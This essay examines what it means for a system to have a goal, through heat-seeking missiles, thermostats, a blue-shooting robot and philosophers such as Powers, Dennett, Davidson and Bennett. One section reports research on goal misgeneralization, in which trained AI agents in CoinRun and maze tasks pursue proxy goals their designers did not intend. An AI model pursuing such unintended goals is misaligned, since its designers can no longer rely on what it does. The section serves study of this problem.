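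Machines raise the same difficulty. The 1943 article describes a light-seeking machine that overshoots by more each time and never recovers. Tugby asks how such a machine, which is goal-directed but never reaches its goal, differs from one that is not goal-directed. We might similarly ask whether a missile that misses was seeking the aircraft or only the heat.

One answer is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it and kept chasing when it dodged. Similarly, a glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, because it would break if somebody dropped it. This answer handles the empty mousehole reasonably well, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the cat's goal was a mouse or a bird, because most cats would have pounced on a bird too.

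We also have to limit the circumstances we consider, because a marble in a bowl would roll to the door if somebody tipped it onto a sloping floor, and we don't conclude that the marble's goal is to reach the door. Tugby finds that the most obvious versions of this answer either face counterexamples or become vacuous. He explores the alternative that goal-directedness is a real power of certain complex systems, one that can't be reduced to facts about how the systems do or would behave.

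### Plasticity, persistence and the marble

Other philosophers still hoped to identify goals from behaviour but looked for a better test than feedback. The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed *plasticity*, a concept that Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* dates to 1947. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. Braithwaite called the set of circumstances in which the system succeeds its "variancy", and the larger this set is, the more plastic the system. A homing missile is therefore more plastic than a cannonball.

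Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, combined plasticity with *persistence*. A system is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from reaching the outcome. Behaviour that is both plastic and persistent is goal-directed in the usual sense.

Neither test mentions feedback, and some biologists thought feedback was not what makes a process goal-directed. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that the biologist Ernst Mayr accepted that negative feedback makes such a process more precise, but thought the essential feature was a program that starts and guides the process, such as the instructions in an animal's genes. Nagel objected that the knee reflex follows such a program but has no goal.

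Nagel's own two tests, plasticity and persistence, also admit too much. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl passes both. It is plastic because it reaches the bottom from any direction, and persistent because it rolls back if pushed away. A pendulum that comes to rest after each gust of wind passes for the same reasons. Near the bottom of a rounded bowl, the force on the marble is even roughly proportional to its distance from the bottom, just as a simple missile's fins tilt further when the angle to the heat is larger.

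The 1943 classification excludes the marble and the pendulum only because they supply no energy of their own. This seems to be the wrong reason. Felix, the American heat-seeking bomb of 1945, fell under gravity, so its descent would also count as passive, even though its seeker was correcting its course.

### Directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff looked more closely at how a response has to fit the circumstances, and called this fit *directive correlation*. For example, suppose a room with a thermostat stays at 20 degrees on a mild evening with the window shut and the heating off. If somebody opens the window, the room loses heat, and the drop in temperature makes the thermostat turn the heating on.

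| | Heating off | Heating on |
|---|---|---|
| Window shut | About 20 degrees | Too hot |
| Window open | Too cold | About 20 degrees |

Of the four combinations of heating and heat loss, the thermostat tends to produce the two that keep the room at 20 degrees. Heating and heat loss are directively correlated with respect to this temperature. The definition requires that one earlier event, here the opening of the window, affect both, and that only the matching combinations lead to the outcome. For a missile, the earlier event is the aircraft's turn, which changes where the aircraft will be and, through the seeker, where the missile will go. If the aircraft turns left and the missile turns right, the missile misses.

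We cannot draw up a similar table for the marble. As long as the bowl keeps its shape, the slope on the left side can only push the marble to the right. Mismatched combinations of position and push are impossible, so nothing has to make the two match. The same is true of a simple pendulum.

Directive correlation therefore gives the expected answer for the marble, the pendulum, the thermostat and an ordinary missile, but it still has trouble with failure. A missile that always overshoots never produces the combination that leads to a hit, so on a strict reading it has no goal, even though slightly weaker corrections would give it one.

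### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel adopted the idea behind the missing combinations as a separate requirement. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Okasha finds the requirement "somewhat obscure", but it is clearly meant to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law, such as the marble's.

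Bedau tried several readings of the requirement. If a system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum qualifies when it hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. If the system needs two independent forces that bring it back to the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when there is a magnet underneath. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. If the two forces also have to work together, the pendulum with the magnet no longer qualifies, but neither does the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, but each responds only to the blood and not to the other.

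Perhaps, then, the restoring force has to be independent of the disturbance. This would exclude nearly everything that has a goal, since a working feedback system matches its response to the disturbance. Nagel's later version allows this match if the system itself produces it. His example is James Watt's governor for steam engines, in which two spinning balls move outwards as the engine speeds up and reduce the flow of steam. When the governor is not attached to the engine, its arms can be spread to any width at any engine speed.

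Bedau replies that the marble also satisfies this version. If we shatter the bowl, nothing pushes the marble back, so the match between disturbance and response depended on the bowl's structure and not only on laws of nature.

This reply is not decisive. A detached governor still has arms that can take any position, and a missile with a disconnected seeker still has fins that can be set at any angle, but a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force to vary. We could therefore require that the responding part be able to respond wrongly while it stays in place. The thermostat and the missile would meet this condition, unlike the marble and the simple pendulum.

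Even so, Bedau imagines a case that may meet this requirement. A pendulum's steel bob hangs from a rubber band in a chamber without gravity, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the chamber's temperature. Somebody could switch off the electromagnet and leave it in place, so the contraption has a part that can fail to respond, but it still doesn't seem to have a goal.

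The results for the four simple cases follow. "Yes" means that the test counts the thing as goal-directed or, for the 1943 article, teleological.

| | 1943 article | Plasticity and persistence | Directive correlation | Nagel's later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No, because it is passive | Yes | No | Yes, according to Bedau |
| Simple pendulum | No, because it is passive | Yes | No | Yes, according to Bedau |
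| Thermostat with heating | Yes, if "final condition" includes a steady state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heat-seeking missile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Whether the marble has to be excluded

Bedau concludes that the marble lacks a goal at least partly because its return to the bottom of the bowl is of no value to anyone, and that complexity is the wrong criterion. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and a person who uses a marble and a bowl to test whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble moves as before, but it is part of a goal-directed system because its movements benefit the animal or the person.

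On this view a missile qualifies because hitting the target benefits the people who use it. This brings back the dependence on users that the 1943 article was meant to avoid. It is also awkward for a missile fired by accident at a friendly aircraft, because the missile would follow the aircraft in the same way even though the hit would benefit nobody.

All these tests are based on the assumption that the marble has no goal. Okasha observes that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they knew which things were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and he doubts that they were entitled to. Nagel did have a reason for excluding the marble, since the word "goal" would no longer distinguish anything if it applied to everything that settles into equilibrium. Tegmark is more permissive and finds goal-oriented behaviour even in a ray of light, so he could perhaps accept the marble too. But the fact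 that the marble rolls downhill already explains its movement, and saying that it is trying to reach the bottom adds nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett later proposed the unity condition, which excludes a goal explanation where a single mechanical generalization covers the same behaviour.

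## What the missile's goal is

If the missile has a goal and the marble does not, we should be able to say what the missile's goal is. Tegmark says that it is to hit a target, but "target" could mean the aircraft the pilot chose or whatever the seeker happens to be following. At least four descriptions fit an ordinary flight:

- to destroy an enemy aircraft
- to hit an aircraft
- to reach a hot object
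- to keep a signal centred

In pure pursuit, the signal is the heat's angle from straight ahead. In proportional navigation, it is the rotation of the line of sight, and it is centred when that rotation is zero. A missile that destroys an enemy jet achieves all four candidate goals, so we cannot tell from a successful flight which one it had, just as Scheffler's cat could have been waiting for a mouse or a bird. We need cases in which the missile would achieve some of the four but not the others.

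### Missiles that followed the sun

The reference page *Raytheon (Philco/General Electric) AAM-N-7/GAR-8/AIM-9 Sidewinder* describes the early Sidewinder as very susceptible to the sun and to reflections from the ground. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, reports that the seeker very often locked on to the sun or clouds. The Taiwanese pilots of 1958 did not have this problem. *Freedom's "Flying Snake"* (Young, 2021) attributes this to chance, because none of them fired at an angle that let the seeker pick up the sun.

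American pilots in Vietnam had to fly lower, and the warm, humid air and hot spots on the ground often drew missiles away from the intended aircraft. According to Young, the share of Sidewinders that brought down an aircraft fell from around 60 per cent in tests and early combat to roughly 10–15 per cent by late 1968. Stray heat contributed to the decline, but crews also fired from unsuitable positions, North Vietnamese pilots learned to dodge, and rough handling damaged some missiles before take-off.

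Pilots can also mislead a heat-seeker by dropping flares, which burn at least as hot as an engine's exhaust. Whether a missile that follows a flare has failed depends on which goal we attribute to it.

| Candidate goal | Missile flies towards the sun | Missile hits a flare | Missile destroys a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy aircraft | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Hit an aircraft | Failure | Failure | Success |
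| Reach a hot object | Failure | Success | Success |
| Keep a signal centred | Success | Success | Success |

The sun is a slightly awkward case for the third candidate. It is a hot object, but it is about 150 million kilometres away and the missile soon runs out of fuel. Anyone who favours this candidate would have to say that the missile was pursuing a goal it had no chance of reaching.

### What the missile is for

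One way to choose between the candidates is to ask what the missile is for. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan developed an influential theory of functions in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which explains why animals still have hearts. A thing can have a function it rarely performs. Sperm are for fertilising eggs, for example, though hardly any of them do. Bringing down aircraft can therefore still be a missile's function even if it succeeds only one time in ten.

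Millikan also allows tools to get functions from their makers' intentions. On either account, the missile's function is to bring down aircraft. Its engineers intended it to do that, and armed forces kept buying Sidewinders because earlier ones had done so. Nobody would have paid for a missile merely to keep a signal centred. On this view, a missile that flies towards the sun has failed, and the pilot who fired it would agree.

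The makers' exact intentions are harder to determine. The Western Standard describes the early Sidewinder as a weapon designed to intercept bombers. Young reports that the Navy's bureaus wanted a missile for large bombers, but that McLean, who led the Sidewinder's development, thought their designs would not deal with the full range of targets. Describing the goal as destroying an enemy also causes a problem, because the Hellcat in the 1953 test was the Navy's own aircraft, so the missile could not have achieved that goal in the test.

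Knowing the missile's function also helps us little in predicting what it will do next. Suppose an astronomer builds an identical device to follow the sun. When both devices follow the sun, the astronomer's succeeds by Millikan's standard and the Navy's fails, although the two would behave identically under the same conditions. Jonas would add that both only serve a purpose and neither has one. Predicting the missile's behaviour matters more for Tegmark's argument, since a person being chased by a missile needs to know where it will go, and its history is only an indirect guide to that.

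### What the signal carries

The American philosopher Fred Dretske studied what signals and thoughts are about. His work bears on the missile's goal because the missile can steer only by what its seeker picks up. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he argued that a signal carries the information that something is true only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is true is 1.

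As long as the electronics are working, a signal from the early seeker makes it practically certain that something hot lies ahead. It doesn't make it certain that the hot thing is an aircraft, because the sun could produce the same signal. By this standard, the signal carries information about heat but not about aircraft, which favours the third candidate, to reach a hot object.

Such a theory leaves very little room for mistakes. Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, raised this objection in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and called it the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a man sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". If his thought is about whatever reliably causes it, then it is about horses or cows on dark nights, and he was right. By the same reasoning, the seeker's signal is about aircraft or the sun or flares, and a missile that turns towards a flare has made no mistake. Even if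 we call all of these "hot objects", the flare is still a correct target.

Dretske's first answer was that a learning period fixes what a signal is about. If a teacher shows a child only horses while teaching her the word "horse", the child makes an error when she later calls a cow a horse. Fodor replied that a cow on a dark night would have prompted the same response if the child had seen one during the lessons. The lessons therefore fit "horse or cow on a dark night" as well as they fit "horse".

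In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske also appealed to functions, and discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards, so bacteria that follow their magnets swim down, away from surface water that contains too much oxygen for them. If somebody moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. We could say that the magnets' function is to point towards safe water, so they are now wrong, or that it is to point along the magnetic field, so they are still right even though the bacteria die. Dretske saw that the example did not settle which. A missile flying towards the sun raises much the same problem. Unlike the bacteria, it has engineers who can tell us what they meant it to follow, but then its goal again depends on their intentions.

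Fodor proposed that a thought is about the cause on which its other causes depend. A cow on a dark night can cause the thought "horse", but only because horses cause it, and horses would still cause it if cows stopped doing so. The thought is therefore about horses. Applied to the missile, this test doesn't pick out aircraft. If every aircraft engine ran cold, the seeker would still respond to the sun. Its responses to the sun and to aircraft both depend on its response to heat, so Fodor's test also picks out hot objects.

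### What the missile keeps steady

William Powers, an American writer on control theory who trained in physics, thought that experiments could show what a feedback system's goal is. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argued that psychologists had misread the engineers' diagrams. In his view, a feedback system controls its input, meaning what it senses, although people usually say that it controls its output, such as where a missile goes. He thought the system varies its output as much as necessary to keep the input where it should be.

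Powers demonstrated the difference by showing people four short bars of light that drifted up and down on a screen, each under its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four bars at once, pushing two up and the other two down. Each person chose one bar and held it as steady as possible. To identify the chosen bar, Powers calculated how much each bar would have moved if the effects of the handle and the disturbance had simply been added together. Three bars moved about as much as expected, and the chosen bar moved far less.

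He then checked that the person could sense the chosen bar by covering it with a strip of cardboard. The person lost control of it, while covering the other bars made no difference. A correlation study would probably have missed the chosen bar. In these experiments, the handle's position typically correlated above 0.99 with the disturbance, which nobody could see. It correlated below 0.1 with the bar that the person was watching and controlling, because successful control leaves very little variation in the bar.

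We can apply the same procedure to an imagined missile that uses pure pursuit. At each step, we disturb one variable and look for a correction.

1. *The aircraft turns.* If the missile flew straight on, the heat would drift away from the centre of its view and it would miss. It turns as well. All four candidates are still possible.
2. *The aircraft changes sides.* Somebody paints a friendly flag on it. The missile's course stays the same, so whether the target is an enemy is not something the missile controls.
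3. *The heat leaves the aircraft.* The pilot shuts down the engine and a flare burns some distance away. The missile heads for the flare while its gap to the aircraft widens, and nothing corrects that gap. This rules out hitting an aircraft.
4. *The signal separates from the approach.* An engineer fixes a small, very hot lamp on a rod in front of the seeker, exactly at the centre of its view. The signal is now centred whichever way the missile points. If a gust swings the missile away from the flare, it makes no correction, so reaching a hot object drops out too.
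5. *The seeker is blind.* With a cap over the seeker, the missile can no longer centre anything. The signal therefore passes the second part of the test, because the missile controls it only when it can sense it.

This leaves only the fourth candidate. It agrees with *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960), which said that the actual effects in the environment are "of no concern at all" to a feedback system. Powers later explained that for such a system to be useful, its designers have to make the input depend strictly on what the user cares about and protect it from everything else. In these terms, the first engineers had failed to protect the missile's input from the sun. Young reports that a Sidewinder version that entered production in 1976 was hard to distract even with countermeasures designed for the purpose. Powers could say that the missile's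 goal had not changed, but that its engineers had tied the signal more closely to aircraft.

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because no missile in service has a lamp on its nose. If we count only the circumstances that missiles actually meet, we could stop at the third step and say that the goal is to reach a hot object. Disturbing one thing after another may never settle how finely we should describe a goal. The test also covers only variables that someone has thought of. For example, some of Powers's subjects controlled the distance between two bars while both bars moved, and an experimenter who checked each bar separately could have concluded that the subjects controlled nothing.

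Another objection is that the same answer would apply to people. If every feedback system controls only its input, a woman who goes out for milk is after certain sights and tastes, not the milk itself. Powers and colleagues accepted something close to this, but they also described people as having many layers of control systems, with the output of a higher system setting the goal of a lower one. If the woman gets home and finds the carton empty, she goes back to the shop, because she can sense more than the look of the carton and act on it. The early missile has no higher layer that could detect that the heat comes from the sun and redirect the missile to another target.

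Powers also used the word "purpose" in a separate sense, to mean the value at which a living thing holds its input. In living things, that value comes from inside. When he asked people to hold a bar at "some other position", they chose the position themselves. The missile's engineers built it to keep its signal centred, so the test can identify what the missile controls without showing that the target value is the missile's own.

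### The robot that shoots at blue

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes a simpler machine that seems to have a goal until something unusual happens. The robot moves forward, sweeps its camera round and measures the colour of the scene. If part of the scene is bluer than a set threshold, the robot stops, fires a laser at that part and moves on. An onlooker would naturally say that its goal is to reduce the number of blue objects.

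Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. Every time the robot enters, it fires at the hologram, without effect, and ignores the projector. If somebody puts a colour-reversing lens over its camera, it shoots at yellow things instead and does nothing to prevent or undo the change. If the robot is given a module with human-level intelligence but the old program still controls the laser, it behaves as before and keeps firing at holograms, even if the module understands them perfectly.

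One could amend the description to say that the robot minimises what looks blue to its present camera, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means drawing a line that twists through every point but predicts nothing. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it carries out its program and doesn't choose actions for their results. If the Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, the goal belonged to the department.

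Like this robot, the missile would not resist someone tampering with its seeker, and it follows a flare for the same reason the robot fires at a hologram. But Powers's test shows a difference. The missile keeps correcting as long as an error remains, while the robot fires and moves on whether or not the blue has gone. The result of the shot affects the robot's behaviour only if it happens to see the same spot again.

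The robot could be said to control the amount of blue in its surroundings, with the hologram as a disturbance too strong for it, much as a blizzard is too strong for a thermostat when somebody leaves the front door open. This is a fair defence in a room where lasers destroy blue objects, since the robot will clear the room and clear it again if somebody brings in more. But the control is loose, and it depends on facts about lasers and paint that play no part in the program. Alexander's argument is therefore stronger against the robot than against the missile. It mainly shows that we should not attribute to the missile a goal about aircraft, but we can still attribute to it a goal about its own signal.

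### Goals that come from training

Some trained AI systems have failed in a way that resembles the missile's pursuit of the sun. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The system is still competent in a new situation, but it pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, because that goal and the intended one had led to the same behaviour in training.

The best-known early demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022). They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. They rewarded the network only for reaching a coin, which was at the far right end of the level in all 100,000 or so training levels. When they moved the coin to random places, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the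 level. Moving the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels made this much less common.

Moving the coin is a disturbance in Powers's sense, and the network did not compensate for it, which is good evidence that it was not pursuing the coin. It would take another experiment to determine whether the network had learned to reach the end of the level or simply to keep going right. Fodor's reply about the learning period applies here too. The training levels fitted "get the coin" and "get to the end" equally well, so the training record alone could not show which the network had learned.

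Langosco and colleagues found a similar result in a game that rewarded the network for opening chests with keys. During training there were more chests than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When keys became plentiful, the network kept collecting more than it could use.

Later work has looked for training methods that make the problem less likely. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used small mazes in which a mouse has to find cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese was in the same corner. Ordinary training aims for a high average score, which a mouse can get by always going to that corner, because it fails only in the few mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The researchers compared this with methods based on *regret*, the gap between the mouse's score in a maze and the best possible score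 there. These methods favour mazes with a large gap, so mazes with the cheese elsewhere came up more often in training, and the mouse was more likely to learn to look for the cheese.

The improvement was not complete. The researchers proved that training rules out this kind of failure if it comes close enough to minimising the worst expected regret, but the methods they tested did not always come that close. The approach also needs some mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner, because a mouse that runs to the corner has no regret to reduce if the cheese is always there.

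The missile and the CoinRun network got their substitute goals in different ways. McLean's team chose heat deliberately, because jet engines give off a lot of it. They also had some warning of what could go wrong, since Young reports that tests in the 1940s had already shown that reflections caused trouble for infrared sensors. The CoinRun network learned to go to the end of the level, a goal nobody had chosen for it, because doing so earned the reward. The researchers confirmed this only by moving the coin.

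This difference makes the problem easier to fix in a missile than in a neural network. An engineer can trace the missile's signal from the seeker to the fins, list the other hot things it might meet, and design a seeker that ignores them. A network's designers usually can't trace what it has learned in this way. They can separate the coin from the end of the level once they notice that the two always appear together, but a large training set contains many such coincidences that nobody has noticed.

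## Whether the missile is best explained by a goal

Powers's test shows what the missile controls, but not that we need a goal to explain why it turns. An engineer could explain the turn with a rule for moving the fins. In step 2 of his argument, Tegmark says that the goal is the more economical explanation, and three philosophers offer ways to test that claim. Daniel Dennett accepts talk of goals wherever it predicts well. Donald Davidson thinks such talk can be justified and still be false, and uses a heat-seeking missile as his example. Jonathan Bennett rejects talk of goals where a single mechanism covers the same behaviour.

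### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances.

In the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle we could predict the chess computer's move by tracing the energy through it, but Dennett thought this would be pointless and enormously laborious. We mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when we say that a flooded computer won't work, and it is the only stance from which we can predict a malfunction. Rough handling damaged some of the Sidewinders in Vietnam before take-off, and a pilot could not have identified them from the wiring diagram or the missile's purpose.

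From the *design stance*, we assume that each part does its job. We expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. If we assume that the missile's seeker, guidance system and fins work as designed, we can predict that the missile will turn when the aircraft turns. We can also predict that an early missile may chase the sun, since it can do this with every part working.

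From the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its move by asking which move is best, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and what the computer knows about the position. Dennett wrote that the best programs of the time had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. If we treat the missile this way, we suppose that it wants to hit the aircraft and knows roughly where the aircraft is, so we expect it to head there.

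Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not think we had to settle whether the computer really has beliefs, because the predictions are the same if we call them "belief-analogues" instead. The choice of stance is practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

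The intentional stance assumes that the system is well designed for its goal, and the chase between the dog and the hare gives some idea of how much error this assumption causes. A perfectly rational dog that knew the hare's speed and direction would choose the ideal lead and catch it after 5.8 time units. If the hare doubled back at time 3, this dog would immediately switch to the same lead on the other side and again catch the hare at 5.8. Someone who assumed that the two dogs using feedback were rational would therefore correctly predict that they catch the hare in both chases, and would predict the time of each catch to within 0.9 time units.

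The same assumption fails badly for the dog on a preset course, which never caught the hare that doubled back. Since the intentional stance can give wrong answers, the fact that it works for a pursuer is some evidence about that pursuer.

### Lecterns and thermostats

Critics object that the stance works too easily. Dennett raised this objection himself in *True Believers*, using the example of a lectern in a lecture hall. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, as this one does.

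Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would not move, so the belief and the desire add nothing to what we can predict. He does allow talk of beliefs and desires for a thermostat. Bennett gives an example of such an explanation in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*: at noon the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Dennett imagines improving the thermostat bit by bit, for example with an eye that can spot people shivering, and thinks there is no particular moment at which it begins to have real beliefs.

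By this standard, the missile is in the same category as the thermostat. Someone who has only seen unguided rockets would expect the missile to fly past an aircraft that turns. Telling them that its goal is to hit the aircraft would correct this expectation.

However, whether a goal adds predictive power depends on what the person predicting already knows. An engineer who understands the thermostat's switch can predict when it will close without mentioning a goal, so for her a goal adds about as little to predicting the thermostat as it does to predicting the lectern. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post with the same title as Dennett's book, similarly argues that Dennett's answer about the lectern presupposes that we don't see purposes in every object. The post accuses him of inconsistency, because he makes being an intentional system depend on how we can successfully regard a thing,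 but also accepts objective limits on when we are justified in regarding it that way.

*True Believers* compares two views of belief. On the first, whether a person has a certain belief is an objective fact about his insides, like whether he has caught a certain virus. On the second, it is more like whether he has style or talent. Dennett wanted a position between the two, on which the facts about belief are objective but we can see them only from the intentional stance.

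Dennett's argument for this uses Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. An Earthling overhears a woman learn by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle. It does not understand how the Earthling did it, because it cannot see that the car would have arrived by another route if a road had been closed. In the passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that such patterns absorb physical disturbances that "might as well be considered random".

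If a gust pushes a heat-seeking missile sideways, nearly every particle in it takes a different path, but the missile still reaches the aircraft. A Martian who calculated only the paths of the particles would miss this pattern. An engineer could explain it using the guidance rule, which already accounts for the missile's recovery from gusts. Dennett's argument therefore gives us a reason to prefer the intentional stance to the physical stance, but in the missile's case it gives us no reason to prefer the intentional stance to the design stance.

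Tegmark's soccer example has the same gap, because the only alternative it gives to explaining the player's movements by her wish to score is a description of her atoms. Nobody has a short rule for how a soccer player moves, so there is no serious explanation between those two. An early missile does follow a short rule, which is to turn in the same direction as the line of sight to its target, a few times as fast.

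Dennett advised in 1971 that we use the intentional stance when we have reason to assume that a system is well designed and doubt that we can practically predict its behaviour from the physical or design stance. A pilot being chased by a missile meets both conditions, but an engineer with the missile's circuit diagram meets only the first, because she can predict its behaviour from its design.

### Davidson's missile

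In his 1982 article *Rational Animals*, Davidson argues that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. An obvious objection is that we explain and sometimes predict what dogs and frogs do by saying what they want and believe. Davidson accepts that these explanations are useful, but uses the missile to argue that their usefulness does not make them true.

Davidson imagines an observer who can find no better explanation of a heat-seeking missile's movements than that it wanted to destroy an airplane and believed it could do so by moving as it did. He grants that this observer might be justified, "but he would be wrong". Davidson says he knows better because he knows that the people who designed and built the missile had the desire and beliefs that the observer ascribed to it, and "not because I know how the missile is designed".

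Davidson does not number his premises, but the argument seems to be this:

1. A thing has beliefs and desires only if it is capable of the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have.
2. The missile is not capable of it.
3. The people who made the missile wanted to destroy aircraft and believed that a device that moved in this way would do so.
4. Their desire and beliefs explain the missile's movements without crediting the missile with a range of behaviour that it lacks.

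The first two premises alone imply that the observer is wrong. The other two explain why his mistake was natural, since what he saw did result from a desire to destroy aircraft, and they provide a better explanation.

Davidson supports the first premise with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and he finds it hard to make sense of the question. He argues that to believe something about a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. As we list these beliefs, we soon reach ones we have no idea how to test for in a dog.

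Davidson goes further and argues that a creature must have the concept of a belief to have any beliefs at all, because it must be capable of surprise. A man who expects a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised when he realises that his belief was false. Davidson suggests that only creatures that communicate in language can have this idea of being right or wrong about a shared world, but he admits that he doesn't know how to prove it and offers an analogy instead. If he were bolted to the earth, he would know only that an object lay somewhere along a line from him, and he would need a second viewpoint to find out where. He thinks two speakers give each other that second viewpoint.

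The argument about the missile does not depend on the part about language, which many people who are sure that dogs have beliefs will reject. Davidson himself says that many animals are far more like humans in the range of their behaviour than missiles are. One could hold that a dog does enough to count as believing something, while a missile, which only steers, does not.

None of this rules out a goal in the narrow sense, which requires only goal-directed behaviour. Davidson's first premise is about beliefs and desires, and he writes that a creature may interact with the world in complex ways, and learn to get more food, "without entertaining any propositions". His observer goes wrong by saying that the missile *wanted* to destroy an airplane and *believed* something about how to do it. Davidson's argument would not apply if the observer had said only that the missile keeps correcting its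 course towards the airplane.

The fourth premise, that the makers' goal explains the missile's movements better than a goal of its own would, is more of a threat to Tegmark. On this view the missile has at most a derived goal. Davidson's explanation works well for why such a machine exists and why it follows hot things. It works less well for why the missile turned left a moment ago, because McLean and his team had no beliefs about this particular aircraft. The makers' desire helps even less when the missile flies towards the sun, which none of them wanted.

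This weakness may come from an ambiguity in the design stance. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) distinguish two versions of it for technical devices, one that presupposes taking the intentional stance towards a designer and one that doesn't. Davidson explains the missile in the first way, since he relies on what its makers wanted and says he doesn't need to know how it works. To predict that the missile will turn left, we need to know what the seeker and the fins do, which we can learn without knowing what anybody wanted.

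### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, is more favourable than Davidson to explaining animals by what they want, but his argument is harder for Tegmark to answer. He starts with the claim that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees. We can instead say that the switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. This second description mentions no goal, and a single mechanism explains all the behaviour it covers. Bennett concludes that the explanation by goals, though perhaps interesting to philosophers, "is false and should be rejected".

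His general rule, the *unity condition*, is that we may explain a class of a system's behaviour by a goal only if no single mechanical generalization covers the same class. A fox hunting a rabbit may run, dig, swim or keep still, and it may be responding to a smell, a sound or a movement in the grass. One mechanism is unlikely to produce all of this and nothing else. In every case, though, the fox has evidence that some action will get it food, and it performs that action. If we know this, we can predict that it will go after the next rabbit, even if we can't say how.

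Bennett explains the difference by how inputs and movements are grouped. A sensory kind groups inputs by what they are like, such as a certain smell, while an evidential kind groups them by what they indicate, such as "there is food over there". A motor kind groups movements by which muscles move, and an instrumental kind groups them by what they are likely to achieve. Bennett thinks that if sensory and motor kinds are enough to cover the behaviour, we are not fully entitled to use evidential or instrumental kinds.

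Bennett tests the rule on a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. It seems natural to say that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks that this is the way to get it. Bennett then supposes that we find one fairly simple mechanism in which the fly's nearness triggers the tongue and the fly's position sets the tongue's direction. He expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and takes this response as evidence for his rule.

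Bennett applies the rule to thermostats and chameleons, but it can be extended to the missile. The early seeker responds to one kind of sensory input, heat from a certain direction, and the fins make one kind of movement. The readings and turns vary, but Bennett allows a single generalization to contain a few variables, so the guidance rule counts as one. It covers every correction the missile makes on its way to an aircraft or a flare, while the explanation that the missile is trying to hit the aircraft fails to predict the corrections toward a flare. The steering therefore fails the unity condition at least as clearly as the chameleon's tongue does.

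The result is less clear for the whole missile. The fuze is a separate mechanism, and no single rule covers both the fins and the fuze, but the goal-based description "it does what will destroy the aircraft" covers both fairly well. Strictly, the missile as a whole might therefore meet the condition. Bennett says the condition is a matter of degree. On his account, explaining behaviour by a goal is unacceptable where there is one mechanism, welcome where there are thousands, and "permissible but not very good" in between. With two mechanisms, the missile is very near the bottom of this scale. A later missile that also recognises shapes and ignores flares would be slightly higher.

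### Objections to the unity condition

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, under Bennett's rule, we would have to say that a creature with only one way of catching flies was not really trying to catch them. It does seem strange to deny that an animal has a goal because it lacks a second method of achieving it.

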